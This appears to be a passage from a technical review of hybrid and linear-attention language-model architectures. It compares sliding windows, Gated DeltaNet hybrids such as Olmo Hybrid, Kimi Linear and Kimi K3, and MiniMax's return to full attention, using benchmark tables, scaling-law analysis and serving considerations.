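The billion-token estimate also assumes that accuracy would hold up, which is doubtful. If each level keeps a share p of the attention weight, L levels keep roughly p^L. The projection uses p = 0.75 and five levels, which would leave about 24%. In one test by Lufkin and colleagues, with p = 0.7 and six levels, accuracy on a mathematics competition fell from 93.1% to 44.0%. Raising p as the tree gets deeper would protect accuracy, but raising it too quickly would make the computation quadratic again. Lufkin and colleagues acknowledge this problem and leave it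 for future work.

### Sliding windows against linear attention

A sliding window is the simplest alternative to linear attention for keeping memory at a fixed size. Several research groups had tried retrofitting, which converts a trained transformer to linear attention with a little extra training, but they had mostly not compared the results with a sliding window. *Sliding-Window Beats Linear Attention* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, Cameron and colleagues, August 2026) made that comparison.

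Trained transformers put a lot of attention on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens are, because they need somewhere to put attention that isn't needed elsewhere. If a sliding window drops these "attention sinks", the model breaks down. Xiao and colleagues avoided this without any further training by keeping the first four tokens along with the most recent 60.

On six short benchmarks, the window kept 99.0% of the original models' average score, about the same as the best retrofitting method, QRWKV6, at 99.1%. The window had the best average for 9 of the 11 models tested. One of those wins is doubtful because the window's scores for QwQ-32B are identical to full attention's on all six benchmarks, which looks like a copying error.

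Those benchmarks evidently require little memory. When the models had to write out solutions to school mathematics problems, the 64-token window failed almost completely. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 75.6% to zero. A 512-token window raised it to 41.7%, ahead of the best retrofit at 29.6%. On a set of RULER tasks, full attention scored 98.6%, the 512-token window 22.7% and the best retrofit 10.9%. The 512-token window had the best average among the fixed-memory methods for every model in the longer tests, but was still far behind full attention.

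Retrofitting puts linear attention at a disadvantage because the rest of the network was trained with full attention and gets limited further training to adapt. Jolicoeur-Martineau and colleagues didn't test models trained from scratch with recurrent layers, or hybrids that keep some full attention. Their results are a good reason to try a window before retrofitting a model, but they provide little evidence about how Gated DeltaNet or Mamba-3 performs in a model designed around it.

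### Cheaper attention inside hybrids

Developers can combine more efficient attention with recurrent layers by using it in the attention layers that remain in a hybrid. Kimi Linear's attention layers use latent attention, and the Qwen model that Lufkin and colleagues converted is a hybrid with ten full-attention layers.

The two kinds of saving multiply, but each leaves less memory for the other to save. At 32,000 tokens, replacing three in four multi-head attention layers with Gated DeltaNet saves about 1,530 mebibytes. If the layers use latent attention instead, the same change reduces memory from 144 mebibytes to 39. That is almost the same percentage, but it saves only 105 mebibytes, about a fifteenth as much. Recurrent layers are still worth having for very long texts or when many people use a model at once.

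A stronger reply is that hybrids also learn better. Merrill and colleagues argue that the purpose of hybrids is "not merely to reduce memory during inference". In their main training run, Olmo Hybrid reached the same loss as Olmo 3 on web text with 35% fewer tokens, and the same MMLU score with 49% fewer. Cheaper attention can't account for this gain, because the recurrent layers replaced Olmo 3's sliding windows, both models trained at about the same speed, and the saving was in tokens. The retrofitting study lacked this kind of comparison between models trained from scratch.

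Olmo Hybrid also did better on long texts, scoring 85.0% on RULER at 64,000 tokens against 70.9% for Olmo 3. More than half of that lead came from preparing the model for long texts differently. When both models used the same method, Olmo Hybrid scored 76.9%. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 was three points ahead. Merrill and colleagues didn't compare their hybrid with a transformer that used learned sparse attention, which can still reach any token in the text.

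## Do hybrids beat transformers in matched comparisons?

Comparing released models doesn't reliably show which architecture learns better. Qwen3 8B, a transformer from Alibaba, outscores Olmo Hybrid on four of the five main benchmark groups that Merrill and colleagues ran, but Alibaba trained it on six times as many tokens. To isolate the effect of architecture, a developer has to train a hybrid and a transformer on the same data with the same settings. The few teams that have come close to this mostly found that the hybrid did better, though the margins varied widely.

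### Olmo Hybrid's main run

Merrill and colleagues trained Olmo Hybrid on about 6 trillion tokens with 512 GPUs and compared it with Olmo 3 7B, a transformer their institute, Ai2, had built a few months earlier. Olmo Hybrid needed 35% fewer training tokens to match the transformer on web text and 49% fewer to match it on MMLU. Because the two models trained at about the same speed, these savings amount to compute gains of about 1.5× and 2×. On six other benchmarks, the token savings ranged from 19% to 58%.

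The 35% figure may be slightly too low, because the hybrid matched the transformer partway through its run, when its learning rate was still about a third of the maximum. Loss usually falls further as developers lower the learning rate at the end of training.

The hybrid had a lower loss but didn't score higher on every benchmark. The table shows scores after the main run and after mid-training, a shorter phase on selected data. The last four rows are benchmarks that Ai2 had not used while developing Olmo 3.

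| Evaluation | Olmo 3, main run | Olmo Hybrid, main run | Olmo 3, mid-training | Olmo Hybrid, mid-training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 23.3 | 27.0 | 59.8 | 61.2 |
| Code | 19.6 | 17.1 | 32.1 | 32.9 |
| Multiple choice, science | 64.0 | 67.4 | 67.3 | 70.9 |
| Multiple choice, other | 71.9 | 75.5 | 78.2 | 81.3 |
| General question answering | 68.5 | 66.8 | 71.3 | 73.6 |
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 31.2 | 35.7 | 36.6 | 43.1 |
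| BBH (reasoning) | 48.6 | 52.2 | 65.9 | 68.6 |
| LBPP (programming) | 6.3 | 2.9 | 17.8 | 17.7 |
| DM Math | 15.7 | 13.2 | 23.8 | 23.7 |

After the main run, the hybrid was behind on code, general question answering and two of the new benchmarks. Mid-training closed these gaps, and the hybrid kept a clear lead on exam-style questions. The early deficit in code doesn't fit well with the theory that hybrids benefit from state tracking, since following variables through a program was the main example of that ability.

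The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of architecture. Merrill and colleagues trained the hybrid on a data mixture they had improved for the larger Olmo 3 32B. A preliminary hybrid run on the older mixture showed similar trends, but only near the beginning of training. They also replaced Olmo 3's improvised learning-rate schedule with a smoother one, and the hybrid had slightly more parameters (7.0 billion against 6.8 billion). In mid-training they doubled the batch size, filtered the data a little more and merged two separately trained copies of the model, as they had for Olmo 3 32B. Some of the hybrid's recovery on code and question answering could therefore come from a better mid-training recipe.

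Training also went more smoothly for the hybrid. Sudden spikes in the gradients, the values used to adjust each parameter, became more frequent in Olmo 3 but stayed rare in Olmo Hybrid. The recurrent layers may have helped, but the new data and schedule could also have contributed.

Olmo 3 is also an unusual transformer to compare with because it uses sliding-window attention. The main run shows that Gated DeltaNet layers replaced the sliding-window layers well, but it doesn't show how the hybrid would have done against a transformer with full attention in every layer.

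### Mixed results after post-training

Ai2 then adapted Olmo Hybrid with the recipe it had used for Olmo 3. The first stage taught the model to write long chains of reasoning. Later stages taught it to answer directly and trained it on pairs of better and worse answers.

| Benchmark | Olmo 3, reasoning stage | Olmo Hybrid, reasoning stage | Olmo 3, final stage | Olmo Hybrid, final stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
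| MMLU | 74.9 | 80.5 | 69.1 | 73.6 |
| AlpacaEval (chat) | 43.9 | 49.0 | 43.3 | 56.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 67.8 | 65.5 | 18.8 | 22.0 |
| BBH | 84.1 | 84.6 | 69.3 | 57.3 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 69.6 | 66.2 | 23.5 | 10.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 20.4 | 10.2 |

The hybrid kept its advantage in knowledge but fell behind on extended reasoning, and by the final stage its AIME scores were at most half of Olmo 3's. Nathan Lambert, who led this work, wrote in *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures*, in the newsletter Interconnects, that his best guess was that the recipe suited Olmo 3 better. Much of the training data consisted of answers from stronger "teacher" models, and a base model that learns differently may need different teachers. This is plausible because Ai2 had developed the recipe over several generations of transformers and had barely begun to adapt it to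 hybrids, but nobody has yet shown that a new recipe would close the gap.

The hybrid's scores also dropped sharply unless the team turned off some optimisations in the serving program vLLM. Merrill and colleagues suspect that small rounding differences accumulate as a recurrent layer updates its state thousands of times. Storing the state with more precision brought the scores back to a similar level.

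Turning off the optimisations made generation much slower. At the time of release, Lambert said the hybrid therefore needed more compute than Olmo 3 for reinforcement learning, in which a model generates many attempts at a problem and learns from the results. Ai2 has since recovered much of the lost speed. For a full reinforcement-learning run at a length of 32,000 tokens, Merrill and colleagues project 58,900 GPU-hours for the hybrid with the optimisations off, 44,200 with them on, and 73,800 for Olmo 3. Olmo 3 7B doesn't use grouped-query attention, which would have lowered its figure.

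### The controlled scaling study

Merrill and colleagues also ran smaller experiments in which only the architecture changed. They trained transformers, pure Gated DeltaNet models and 3:1 hybrids at seven sizes, from 60 million to about a billion parameters. At each size, they measured the average loss on 11 collections of text after 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 training tokens per parameter. They then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law to the 35 measurements for each architecture.

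With all five constants free to vary, the exponents were nearly the same for both architectures. The parameter exponent α was 0.25 for the transformer and 0.23 for the hybrid, and the data exponent β was 0.21 and 0.22. The margins of error were several times larger than these differences. The coefficients were just as uncertain, and Ai2's *Introducing Olmo Hybrid* (2026) acknowledges that the differences between them aren't statistically conclusive.

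To get a sharper comparison, Merrill and colleagues set both exponents to 0.22 for every architecture and fitted the other three constants again. The data coefficient B was then 83.7 for the hybrid and 94.9 for the transformer, and the 95% intervals didn't overlap. If E and A are equal and the models are the same size, the hybrid's token saving is

(94.9 / 83.7)^(1/0.22) ≈ 1.134^4.55 ≈ 1.77

A coefficient about 12% lower would therefore let the hybrid reach the same loss with about 43% fewer tokens.

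However, E and A are not quite equal in this fit: the hybrid's A is slightly lower, but its E is about 0.03 higher. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 5.5 trillion tokens, the higher E would cancel the benefit of its lower A and B almost exactly. Olmo Hybrid finished with a loss of about 2.14, against 2.17 for Olmo 3, so either the fitted difference in E is wrong or other changes to the training run helped the hybrid. The intervals for E overlap, so an error in E is quite possible. The 1.77× is best read as an estimate of the benefit of the lower B alone.

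Merrill and colleagues used the first fit, with all five constants free, to project savings for larger models. The table shows how many tokens each architecture would need to reach a loss of 2.474, the lowest in their experiments.

| Parameters | Transformer's tokens | Hybrid's tokens | Saving | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 777 billion | 587 billion | 1.32× | 0.67× to 4.02× |
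| 3 billion | 90 billion | 57 billion | 1.57× | 1.11× to 2.50× |
| 7 billion | 35 billion | 21 billion | 1.68× | 0.91× to 3.47× |
| 30 billion | 13 billion | 7.2 billion | 1.82× | 0.77× to 4.98× |
| 70 billion | 9.0 billion | 4.8 billion | 1.89× | 0.71× to 5.81× |

Only the interval for 3 billion parameters excludes 1×, which would mean no saving. The rise from 1.3× to 1.9× also doesn't show that the saving grows with training compute, because the target loss is the same in every row and larger models reach it with far less data. The 70-billion-parameter transformer would need only 9 billion tokens, fewer than any developer would use to train a model that size. By the 6ND rule, it would use about 3.8 × 10²¹ FLOPs, slightly less than the 1-billion-parameter one.

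Projections by compute are more useful for judging a large training run. At 10²⁰ FLOPs, within the range of the experiments, the predicted loss is 2.78 for the transformer and 2.71 for the hybrid, and the interval for the difference excludes zero. At 10²² FLOPs, the predictions are 2.308 and 2.267, and the interval for the hybrid's lead of 0.042 runs from −0.06 to 0.14. The small experiments therefore can't establish that the hybrid would still be ahead at that scale.

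The fits predicted the final losses of both 7-billion-parameter models to within 0.3%, which is good for such a long extrapolation. For Olmo 3 32B, the error was 1.7%, or about 0.03 in loss, which is as large as the difference between the two architectures at 7 billion parameters.

### Which recurrent layer, and how many?

The same experiments included other designs. The table gives bits per byte on a group of mathematics, code and question-answering benchmarks, where lower is better. Merrill and colleagues matched the models' width and number of layers rather than their parameter count, so the last column gives each "1B" model's actual size.

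| Architecture | 190M | 760M | 1B | Actual parameters at 1B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.950 | 0.747 | 0.682 | 1.28 billion |
| Pure Gated DeltaNet | 0.895 | 0.722 | 0.677 | 1.55 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid, 1:1 | 0.896 | 0.724 | 0.674 | 1.41 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid, 3:1 | 0.891 | 0.717 | 0.669 | 1.48 billion |
| Gated DeltaNet hybrid, 7:1 | 0.892 | 0.721 | 0.675 | 1.52 billion |
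| Pure Mamba-2 | 0.941 | 0.750 | 0.718 | 1.42 billion |
| Mamba-2 hybrid, 3:1 | 0.921 | 0.732 | 0.698 | 1.39 billion |

The exact ratio mattered little, but spreading the attention layers evenly through the network worked slightly better than putting most of them in the middle. Pure Gated DeltaNet did slightly better than the transformer at the largest size, but it had 21% more parameters, and these benchmarks don't test long-range recall. The 3:1 hybrid also had an advantage, with 16% more parameters than the transformer. The scaling-law fits correct for this by using the exact parameter counts, but the scores in the table don't.

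Mamba-2 came out far behind at a billion parameters, which conflicts with other research. In tests by Waleffe and colleagues, Nvidia's Mamba-2 hybrid had beaten a transformer at 8 billion parameters. Bae, Acun and colleagues, mainly at Meta, also got good results from Mamba-2 hybrids in *Hybrid Architectures for Language Models* (2026), which compared models of up to 3 billion parameters. In one set of experiments, every model had a billion parameters, read passages of 8,192 tokens and used 4.5 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. The hybrids beat both pure designs by up to 2.9% on benchmarks with a few solved examples in the prompt. They also beat transformers that combined full attention with sliding windows.

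Some of that advantage comes from comparing the models at equal compute. At this size and length, a transformer uses about 18% more FLOPs per passage than Mamba-2, so a hybrid can train on more text than a transformer for the same budget. But the extra text can't explain why the hybrids also beat pure Mamba-2, which uses even less compute per passage.

The Mamba-2 hybrid beat the transformer at the six smaller sizes and lost only at the largest, although Interconnects ranks it below the transformer and reports that the gaps persisted as the models grew. Pure Mamba-2 was 0.003 behind the transformer at 760 million parameters and 0.036 behind at a billion. The models at these two sizes have the same number of layers and heads and differ only in width. Such a sudden drop seems more likely to come from a setting that didn't suit the wider Mamba-2 models than from a steady weakness of the design.

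Merrill and colleagues' Mamba-2 result at a billion parameters probably reflects, at least in part, implementation or tuning. They used the same optimiser settings for every architecture, which is fair in one sense but can favour designs that suit those settings. They also gave every Mamba-2 layer a feed-forward layer, which they describe as slightly non-standard. This is unlikely to explain the result, because their Mamba-2 models did worse without the extra layers and Bae and colleagues used the same arrangement successfully. Gated DeltaNet still scored better at all seven sizes, so Merrill and colleagues had good reason to choose it.

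Bae and colleagues also tested layers in which half the heads use attention and the other half use Mamba-2. This design gave the best balance of quality and speed, although putting attention and Mamba-2 in separate layers is simpler and more common.

### Kimi Linear

The best evidence from a company is Kimi Linear, which Moonshot published in October 2025. Zhang and colleagues trained a hybrid with 48 billion total parameters, 3 billion of them active, and a transformer with latent attention in every layer. Both used the same recipe and 1.4 trillion tokens. By the 6ND rule, that is about 2.5 × 10²² FLOPs each, roughly a tenth of Olmo Hybrid's compute. The transformer was a stronger baseline than Olmo 3 in one respect, because all its layers could attend to the whole text.

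The hybrid beat the transformer on short texts, on long texts and in reinforcement learning. On MMLU-Pro, at a context of 4,096 tokens, it scored 51.0 to the transformer's 47.2. On RULER at 128,000 tokens, Zhang and colleagues report a score of 84.3 and a speedup of 3.98×. At a million tokens, the hybrid generated each token about six times as fast as the transformer. The reinforcement-learning result suggests that Olmo Hybrid's trouble with reasoning is not a general weakness of hybrids.

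The saving in training compute was much smaller than these scores might suggest. Moonshot fitted scaling curves to a series of smaller models and found that the transformer needed about 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid to reach the same loss. Evidently, a small difference in loss can accompany a larger difference on a particular benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a third model, a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet in place of KDA. It scored 47.9 on MMLU-Pro, only 0.7 points above the transformer, so most of the improvement on this benchmark came from the better recurrent layer rather than from mixing recurrence with attention. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), from another developer, reports that switching from Gated DeltaNet to KDA lowered the loss by about 0.02 in models with 5 to 15 billion parameters and improved mathematics scores by 2 to 6 points. Losses on different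 texts aren't strictly comparable, but for comparison, the gap between Olmo Hybrid and Olmo 3 was 0.03. Moonshot later used the design in Kimi K3, which Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, describes as essentially Kimi Linear enlarged from 48 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters.

### A less favourable result

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Hybrid Linear Attention*, found much less difference between hybrids and transformers. They trained 72 models, half with 340 million parameters and half with 1.3 billion, using six kinds of recurrent layer. For each kind they tried 3, 6, 12 and 24 recurrent layers per attention layer, and a version with no attention.

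At 340 million parameters, the transformer averaged 44.4% on six short benchmarks. The best model from each of six recurrent families scored between 43.6% and 45.6%, and only two beat the transformer. Even this comparison favours the recurrent families, because it uses the best of several models from each family but only one transformer. The best Gated DeltaNet model was the pure recurrent one, at 44.2%.

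These models trained on only 20 billion tokens, and differences of about a point could be noise. The study also used an educational web dataset, while Merrill and colleagues measured loss on 11 kinds of text, including code and scientific papers. Still, it shows that adding recurrent layers doesn't reliably improve a small model, even when a 3:1 Gated DeltaNet hybrid does well in another group's tests.

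Wang and colleagues found that the ratio of recurrent to attention layers hardly affected ordinary language modelling but strongly affected recall. A developer who picks a ratio by training loss alone could therefore easily keep too few attention layers. They recommend three to six recurrent layers per attention layer to match a transformer's recall. The recurrent layer that performs best by itself doesn't always make the best hybrid, presumably because attention makes up for some weaknesses and not others.

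### A fixed saving or a growing one?

Merrill and colleagues say the hybrid's compute saving grows steadily with scale, but their results give little support for this. Their fitted curves predict that a transformer would need about 1.7× the hybrid's compute to match it at 10²⁰ FLOPs, and only slightly more than 1.7× at 10²². In the 7-billion-parameter run, which used over 2 × 10²³ FLOPs, the saving on web text was about 1.5×. On the benchmarks in the ablation table, the 3:1 hybrid's lead shrank from 0.030 at 760 million parameters to 0.013 at a billion, though single runs are noisy.

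Any growth in the projected saving comes from E. When all constants were fitted freely, the hybrid had a lower E, 1.60 against 1.65, a difference that would matter more as the other two terms shrank. But when the exponents were held equal, the hybrid's E was higher, and Merrill and colleagues concluded that its apparent advantage in E was probably an artefact of the fitting. Without that advantage, the evidence suggests that the hybrid has a better coefficient but not a better exponent, as their theory of expressiveness predicts. Bae and colleagues' scaling analysis also suggests this, since the slope for hybrids lay between those for transformers and Mamba-2.

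A saving of 1.7× equals about four and a half months of growth in training compute, at the 4.1-fold annual rate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Moonshot's saving of 1.16× equals five or six weeks. None of these studies can rule out a slightly better exponent for hybrids, because the largest matched runs used a tiny fraction of the compute used to train a frontier model. If the hybrid's compute exponent were 0.120 and the transformer's 0.115, a saving of 1.7× at 10²³ FLOPs would grow to about 2.5× at 10²⁷, or roughly eight months of compute growth. Merrill and colleagues could not have detected a difference that small between the exponents.

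## What happened when developers built large models with these designs?

Two Chinese companies have built hybrids far larger than those in the matched comparisons, but they drew opposite conclusions about the design. MiniMax released its hybrid in January 2025 and returned to full attention that October. The same month, Moonshot published Kimi Linear, which it later scaled up into Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model at the time.

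### MiniMax's hybrid

MiniMax-Text-01 had 456 billion parameters, about 46 billion of them active. Of its 80 layers, 70 used Lightning Attention, the fixed-decay layer found in Ling 2.5, and 10 used full attention. *MiniMax-01* (2025) describes earlier tests of hybrids with a billion parameters, which combined full attention in every eighth layer with either one of three kinds of linear layer or sliding windows. The team did not consider windows longer than 1,024 tokens because they made training slower than Lightning Attention did.

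In June 2025, MiniMax turned the same network into a reasoning model, M1. A fixed-size memory should save the most in reasoning models because they write very long answers. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) presents Lightning Attention as an efficient way for a model to compute longer before answering.

MiniMax's next model, M2, used full attention in all 62 layers. After many people asked why the company had returned to full attention, Haohai Sun, who led M2's main training run, published *Why Did M2 End Up as a Full Attention Model?* Sun wrote that when MiniMax was developing Text-01, hybrids looked as good as full attention on the standard benchmarks, including MMLU and BBH, but at a larger scale they showed clear deficits in multi-hop reasoning, where a model has to combine several facts or steps to reach an answer.

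MiniMax designed extra tests for this weakness and improved the hybrid until it seemed to match full attention on them. But the team didn't know whether those tests would still predict real performance in a larger model, or whether the hybrid had other weaknesses that nobody had thought to test for. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), the model's technical report, gives the same reasons. Neither explanation includes scores for the multi-hop deficit, so outsiders can't judge how large it was.

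Sun also complained about how much computation it takes to compare architectures. Harder tasks need far more of it before a difference between two models stands out from chance. If two models each solve about half of 500 tasks, for example, chance alone will often put them three points apart. Architectures also respond differently to different data, so the result of an experiment might reverse when the training mixture changes from one month to the next.

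### A failed conversion to sliding windows

In MiniMax's account of M2, the only attention experiments with published scores tested sliding windows, not linear attention. The company replaced some of the full attention in existing models with sliding windows and continued training them for hundreds of billions to trillions of tokens. It tried several proportions of the two kinds of attention and also mixed them within a layer. The table shows some of the results from *The MiniMax-M2 Series*. The last four rows show how the models performed as agents, carrying out tasks in many steps, after further training on example answers.

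| Benchmark | Full attention | With sliding windows |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 85.5 | 85.6 |
| RULER, common words, 32,000 tokens | 99.0 | 99.0 |
| RULER, common words, 128,000 tokens | 90.0 | 72.0 |
| RULER, several queries, 128,000 tokens | 99.0 | 93.0 |
| Translation into a rare language from a grammar book | 44.8 | 27.2 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 54.7 | 50.2 |
| τ²-Bench, telecom support | 32.5 | 21.0 |
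| τ²-Bench, retail support | 62.3 | 67.5 |
| XBench-ds (web research) | 58.0 | 63.0 |

The sliding-window model scored much worse on long texts because a window can't reach the relevant passage. The agent results are less clear. The sliding-window model won two of the four tests shown, and SWE-bench Verified has only 500 tasks, so a gap of 4.5 points could be partly chance. MiniMax wanted M2 mainly for agents working through long histories, and the retrieval losses were enough to rule out sliding windows for that purpose.

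Sun thinks the conversion failed because a model's long-range attention patterns form early in training. Some attention heads specialise in finding earlier passages, and continued training could hardly change them. MiniMax could have left those heads with full attention, but it had no reliable way to find them all. If this is right, the experiment is better evidence about converting a finished transformer than about training a mixed model from the start.

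Xiaomi got a different result with sliding windows a few months later. In the *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), a model with windows of only 128 tokens in some layers did better on difficult reasoning than one with full attention in every layer. Without a learned adjustment for attention sinks, the windowed model did noticeably worse on general benchmarks. Sun had said MiniMax's trouble was unrelated to sinks. Two competent teams therefore disagreed even about sliding windows, which are much simpler than recurrent layers.

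MiniMax continued trying to reduce the compute that attention requires. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* predicts that subquadratic methods will matter more as texts get longer and chips improve more slowly. In 2026, the company used sparse attention in almost every layer of M3, after its matched test had found little difference from full attention. M3 still stores every token, so it saves less memory than a linear hybrid would, but it avoids the likely cause of the multi-hop problem, which was selecting in advance what information to discard.

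### From Kimi Linear to Kimi K3

After Kimi Linear, a hybrid, did better in Moonshot's matched tests, the company built a much larger hybrid, Kimi K3. Moonshot released the model on July 16, 2026, and its weights on July 27. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, 58 times as many as Kimi Linear, and about 104 billion are active for each token. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, 69 of the model's 93 layers use Kimi Delta Attention (KDA) and the other 24 use latent attention with an added gate.

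K3's layers follow Kimi Linear's pattern of three KDA layers and one attention layer. The last layer breaks the pattern by using attention, so that it can access the whole text. Like Kimi Linear, K3 relies on KDA for word order, and Raschka regards it as the first model near the frontier with no position markers in any layer.

K3 performed close to the best closed models, though not quite as well overall. In late July, it scored 57.1 on Artificial Analysis's index, which combines many benchmarks, according to CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 59.9, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 58.9, and the next-best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, scored 51.1. K3 also immediately took first place on WebDev Arena, where people compare websites built by unnamed models, according to GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*.

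Moonshot's own results look similar. On the nine coding benchmarks in the model card, K3 came first on two, Fable 5 on five and GPT-5.6 Sol on two. K3's win on SWE-Marathon is doubtful because Fable 5 triggered a fallback on 35% of the tasks, which may have lowered its score. Moonshot acknowledged in its launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), that K3 still trailed both models overall and that users would notice a gap.

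### How much did the attention design contribute?

Moonshot AI says that K3 turns compute into performance about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, released a year earlier. If training compute grows 4.1-fold a year, a 2.5-fold gain equals nearly eight months of growth. But KDA was only one of the changes. K3 also had a new design for its experts, better training methods, better data, and "attention residuals", which let a layer draw directly on the output of much earlier layers. Raschka reports that these residuals lowered the loss slightly but consistently and made training about 4% more expensive.

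The launch post and the abstract of the technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), both give 2.5× as a single combined figure for these changes. The best available guide to KDA's share is the earlier scaling experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which a transformer needed 1.16 times as much compute as the hybrid. That transformer used latent attention, as K2 does, so the comparison is relevant. If the same saving carried over to K3, KDA would account for about 16% of the gain on a logarithmic scale, and the other changes would account for a factor of 2.2.

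This estimate is rough because Moonshot modified KDA before using it in K3, the saving might change with scale, and the gains from different improvements often overlap. Training a matched transformer for comparison would have cost about as much as training K3, so the evidence that KDA helps a model learn still comes from much smaller runs. K3's scores do show that a model with three-quarters of its layers recurrent can come within a few points of the best closed models.

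KDA's effect on memory is easier to calculate. CodePointer works out that each latent-attention layer in K3 stores 1,152 bytes per token, while the 69 KDA layers together need a fixed 222 mebibytes for each text. The table compares K3 with the same model using latent attention in all 93 layers.

| Text length (tokens) | All latent attention | K3's hybrid | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 105 MiB | 249 MiB | 0.4× |
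| 32,768 | 3,348 MiB | 1,086 MiB | 3.1× |
| 1,048,576 | 104.6 GiB | 27.2 GiB | 3.8× |

The hybrid uses more memory than the alternative on texts shorter than about 2,900 tokens. On longer texts its saving approaches a limit of 3.9×, because the caches of its 24 attention layers keep growing. A million-token text still takes about 29 gigabytes, over 30 times as much as in DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, which has no recurrent layers. V4.1-Flash is a much smaller model, but that explains only part of the gap. By 2026, compressing the attention cache could save more memory than replacing three-quarters of it.

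### Getting the models to run efficiently

Sun named three practical obstacles to serving a linear-attention model and expected engineers to solve all of them. The first was that such models are far more sensitive to rounding than full attention. MiniMax had serious precision problems while training M1 with reinforcement learning, and thought it should have noticed them earlier.

Moonshot faced a related problem in KDA. The software processes text in short blocks and divides by the accumulated decay within each block. If a channel keeps only a thousandth of its contents at each token, dividing by the decay after 16 tokens means multiplying by 10⁴⁸, but the 16-bit numbers used in training only go up to about 3 × 10³⁸. Kimi Linear avoided the overflow by using a slower calculation for part of each block.

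In *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on the technical report, Diogenes explains how Moonshot removed it. In K3, a channel keeps at least e⁻⁵, or about 0.7%, of its contents at each token. Over a block of 16 tokens, the largest multiplier is then e⁸⁰, or about 6 × 10³⁴, which fits. The whole calculation can therefore run on the parts of the chip built for multiplying matrices. By CodePointer's figures, these are about 15 times as fast as the general-purpose parts on an Nvidia H100.

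Developers haven't fully solved the problem of storing the state in low precision. According to CodePointer, vLLM's code for K3 assumes 32-bit numbers for the main part of the state. This nearly doubles the fixed memory, so the hybrid saves memory only on texts longer than about 5,700 tokens.

The second obstacle was prefix caching, which reuses work between requests that begin with the same text. LMSYS (2026), the organisation behind the serving program SGLang, points out that many requests can share a single copy of an attention layer's cache, but recurrent layers need saved copies of their changing state. Moonshot wrote a caching method for KDA and contributed it to vLLM.

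This had to work well for K3 to be affordable. A coding agent resends its whole history with every step, and Moonshot AI reports that over 90% of the input in coding work is text the model has already processed. At launch, the company charged $3.00 per million tokens for new input and $0.30 for reused input. A customer reusing 90% would pay an average of $0.57 per million input tokens, less than a fifth of the price of new input.

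The saved copies take up memory too. With 32-bit numbers, one copy of K3's recurrent state is as large as the attention layers' cache for about 16,000 tokens. Since vLLM saves a copy every 32,000 tokens, the copies can make the stored cache of a long conversation about 50% larger.

Sun's third obstacle was speculative decoding, which speeds up generation by having a small model predict the next few tokens and the large one check them all at once. When a prediction is wrong, a transformer can discard the last few entries in its cache. A recurrent layer has already updated its state with the wrong tokens, so the software has to restore an earlier state. Tim Rots's open-source project *Kimi K3* (2026), which rebuilds the design from Moonshot's technical report, includes a method for this called ReplaySSM among K3's serving features.

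Moonshot therefore had working answers to most of the problems on MiniMax's list within nine months, and it published much of the code. It also had help that earlier challengers lacked, because Moonshot says an early version of K3 did most of the team's work on optimising GPU code late in the project. Merity had complained in 2019 that improved LSTMs lacked fast software. If AI systems can write such software, the transformer's mature tools give it less of an advantage than they used to.

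### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23, 2026, and released its weights on November 4. The model keeps all 69 of K3's KDA layers but, as Raschka describes, replaces the 24 latent-attention layers with DeepSeek's sparse attention, which attends only to selected tokens instead of the entire text.

Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as a version of K3 with much more post-training, so the company changed the attention in a network it had already trained. DeepSeek had converted V3.2 the same way. MiniMax's conversion to sliding windows had failed, probably because a window removes distant tokens, while learned selection lets an attention head keep using the passages it was trained to attend to.

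Sparse attention probably contributed little to K3.1 Pro's higher scores, since it is mainly a way to reduce computation. On Moonshot's own test of long coding tasks, K3.1 Pro scored 61.2% against K3's 56.0%, and the company credits larger-scale reinforcement learning. Moonshot also cut the price by a third, to $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, though it could have done so for commercial reasons.

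By then K3.1 Pro was level with most of the closed models. The software developer Willison (2026) reported in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it had an Artificial Analysis score of 55, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, which all had 53. Only Claude Opus 5.5 scored higher, at 58. Willison called it the first time an open-weight model had scored so well against the frontier. K3 had scored 57.1 in July, but apparently on a different scale. The newer scores predate Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so Moonshot's relative position has probably slipped.

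### Why the two companies disagreed

MiniMax and Moonshot had tested quite different hybrids. MiniMax's Lightning Attention fades all stored information at a fixed rate and can't correct an outdated value, while Moonshot's KDA can fade and correct information selectively. MiniMax also used full attention in only one layer in eight, compared with about one in four for Moonshot. Its ratio of seven recurrent layers to each attention layer was just outside the range that Wang and colleagues later recommended for good recall.

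MiniMax's report of a deficit in multi-hop reasoning is believable even without scores. Multi-hop reasoning requires several accurate lookups in a row, so weak recall is likely to hurt it. Nvidia's Mamba-2 hybrid showed a similar weakness in 2024 when it had to combine facts from several documents.

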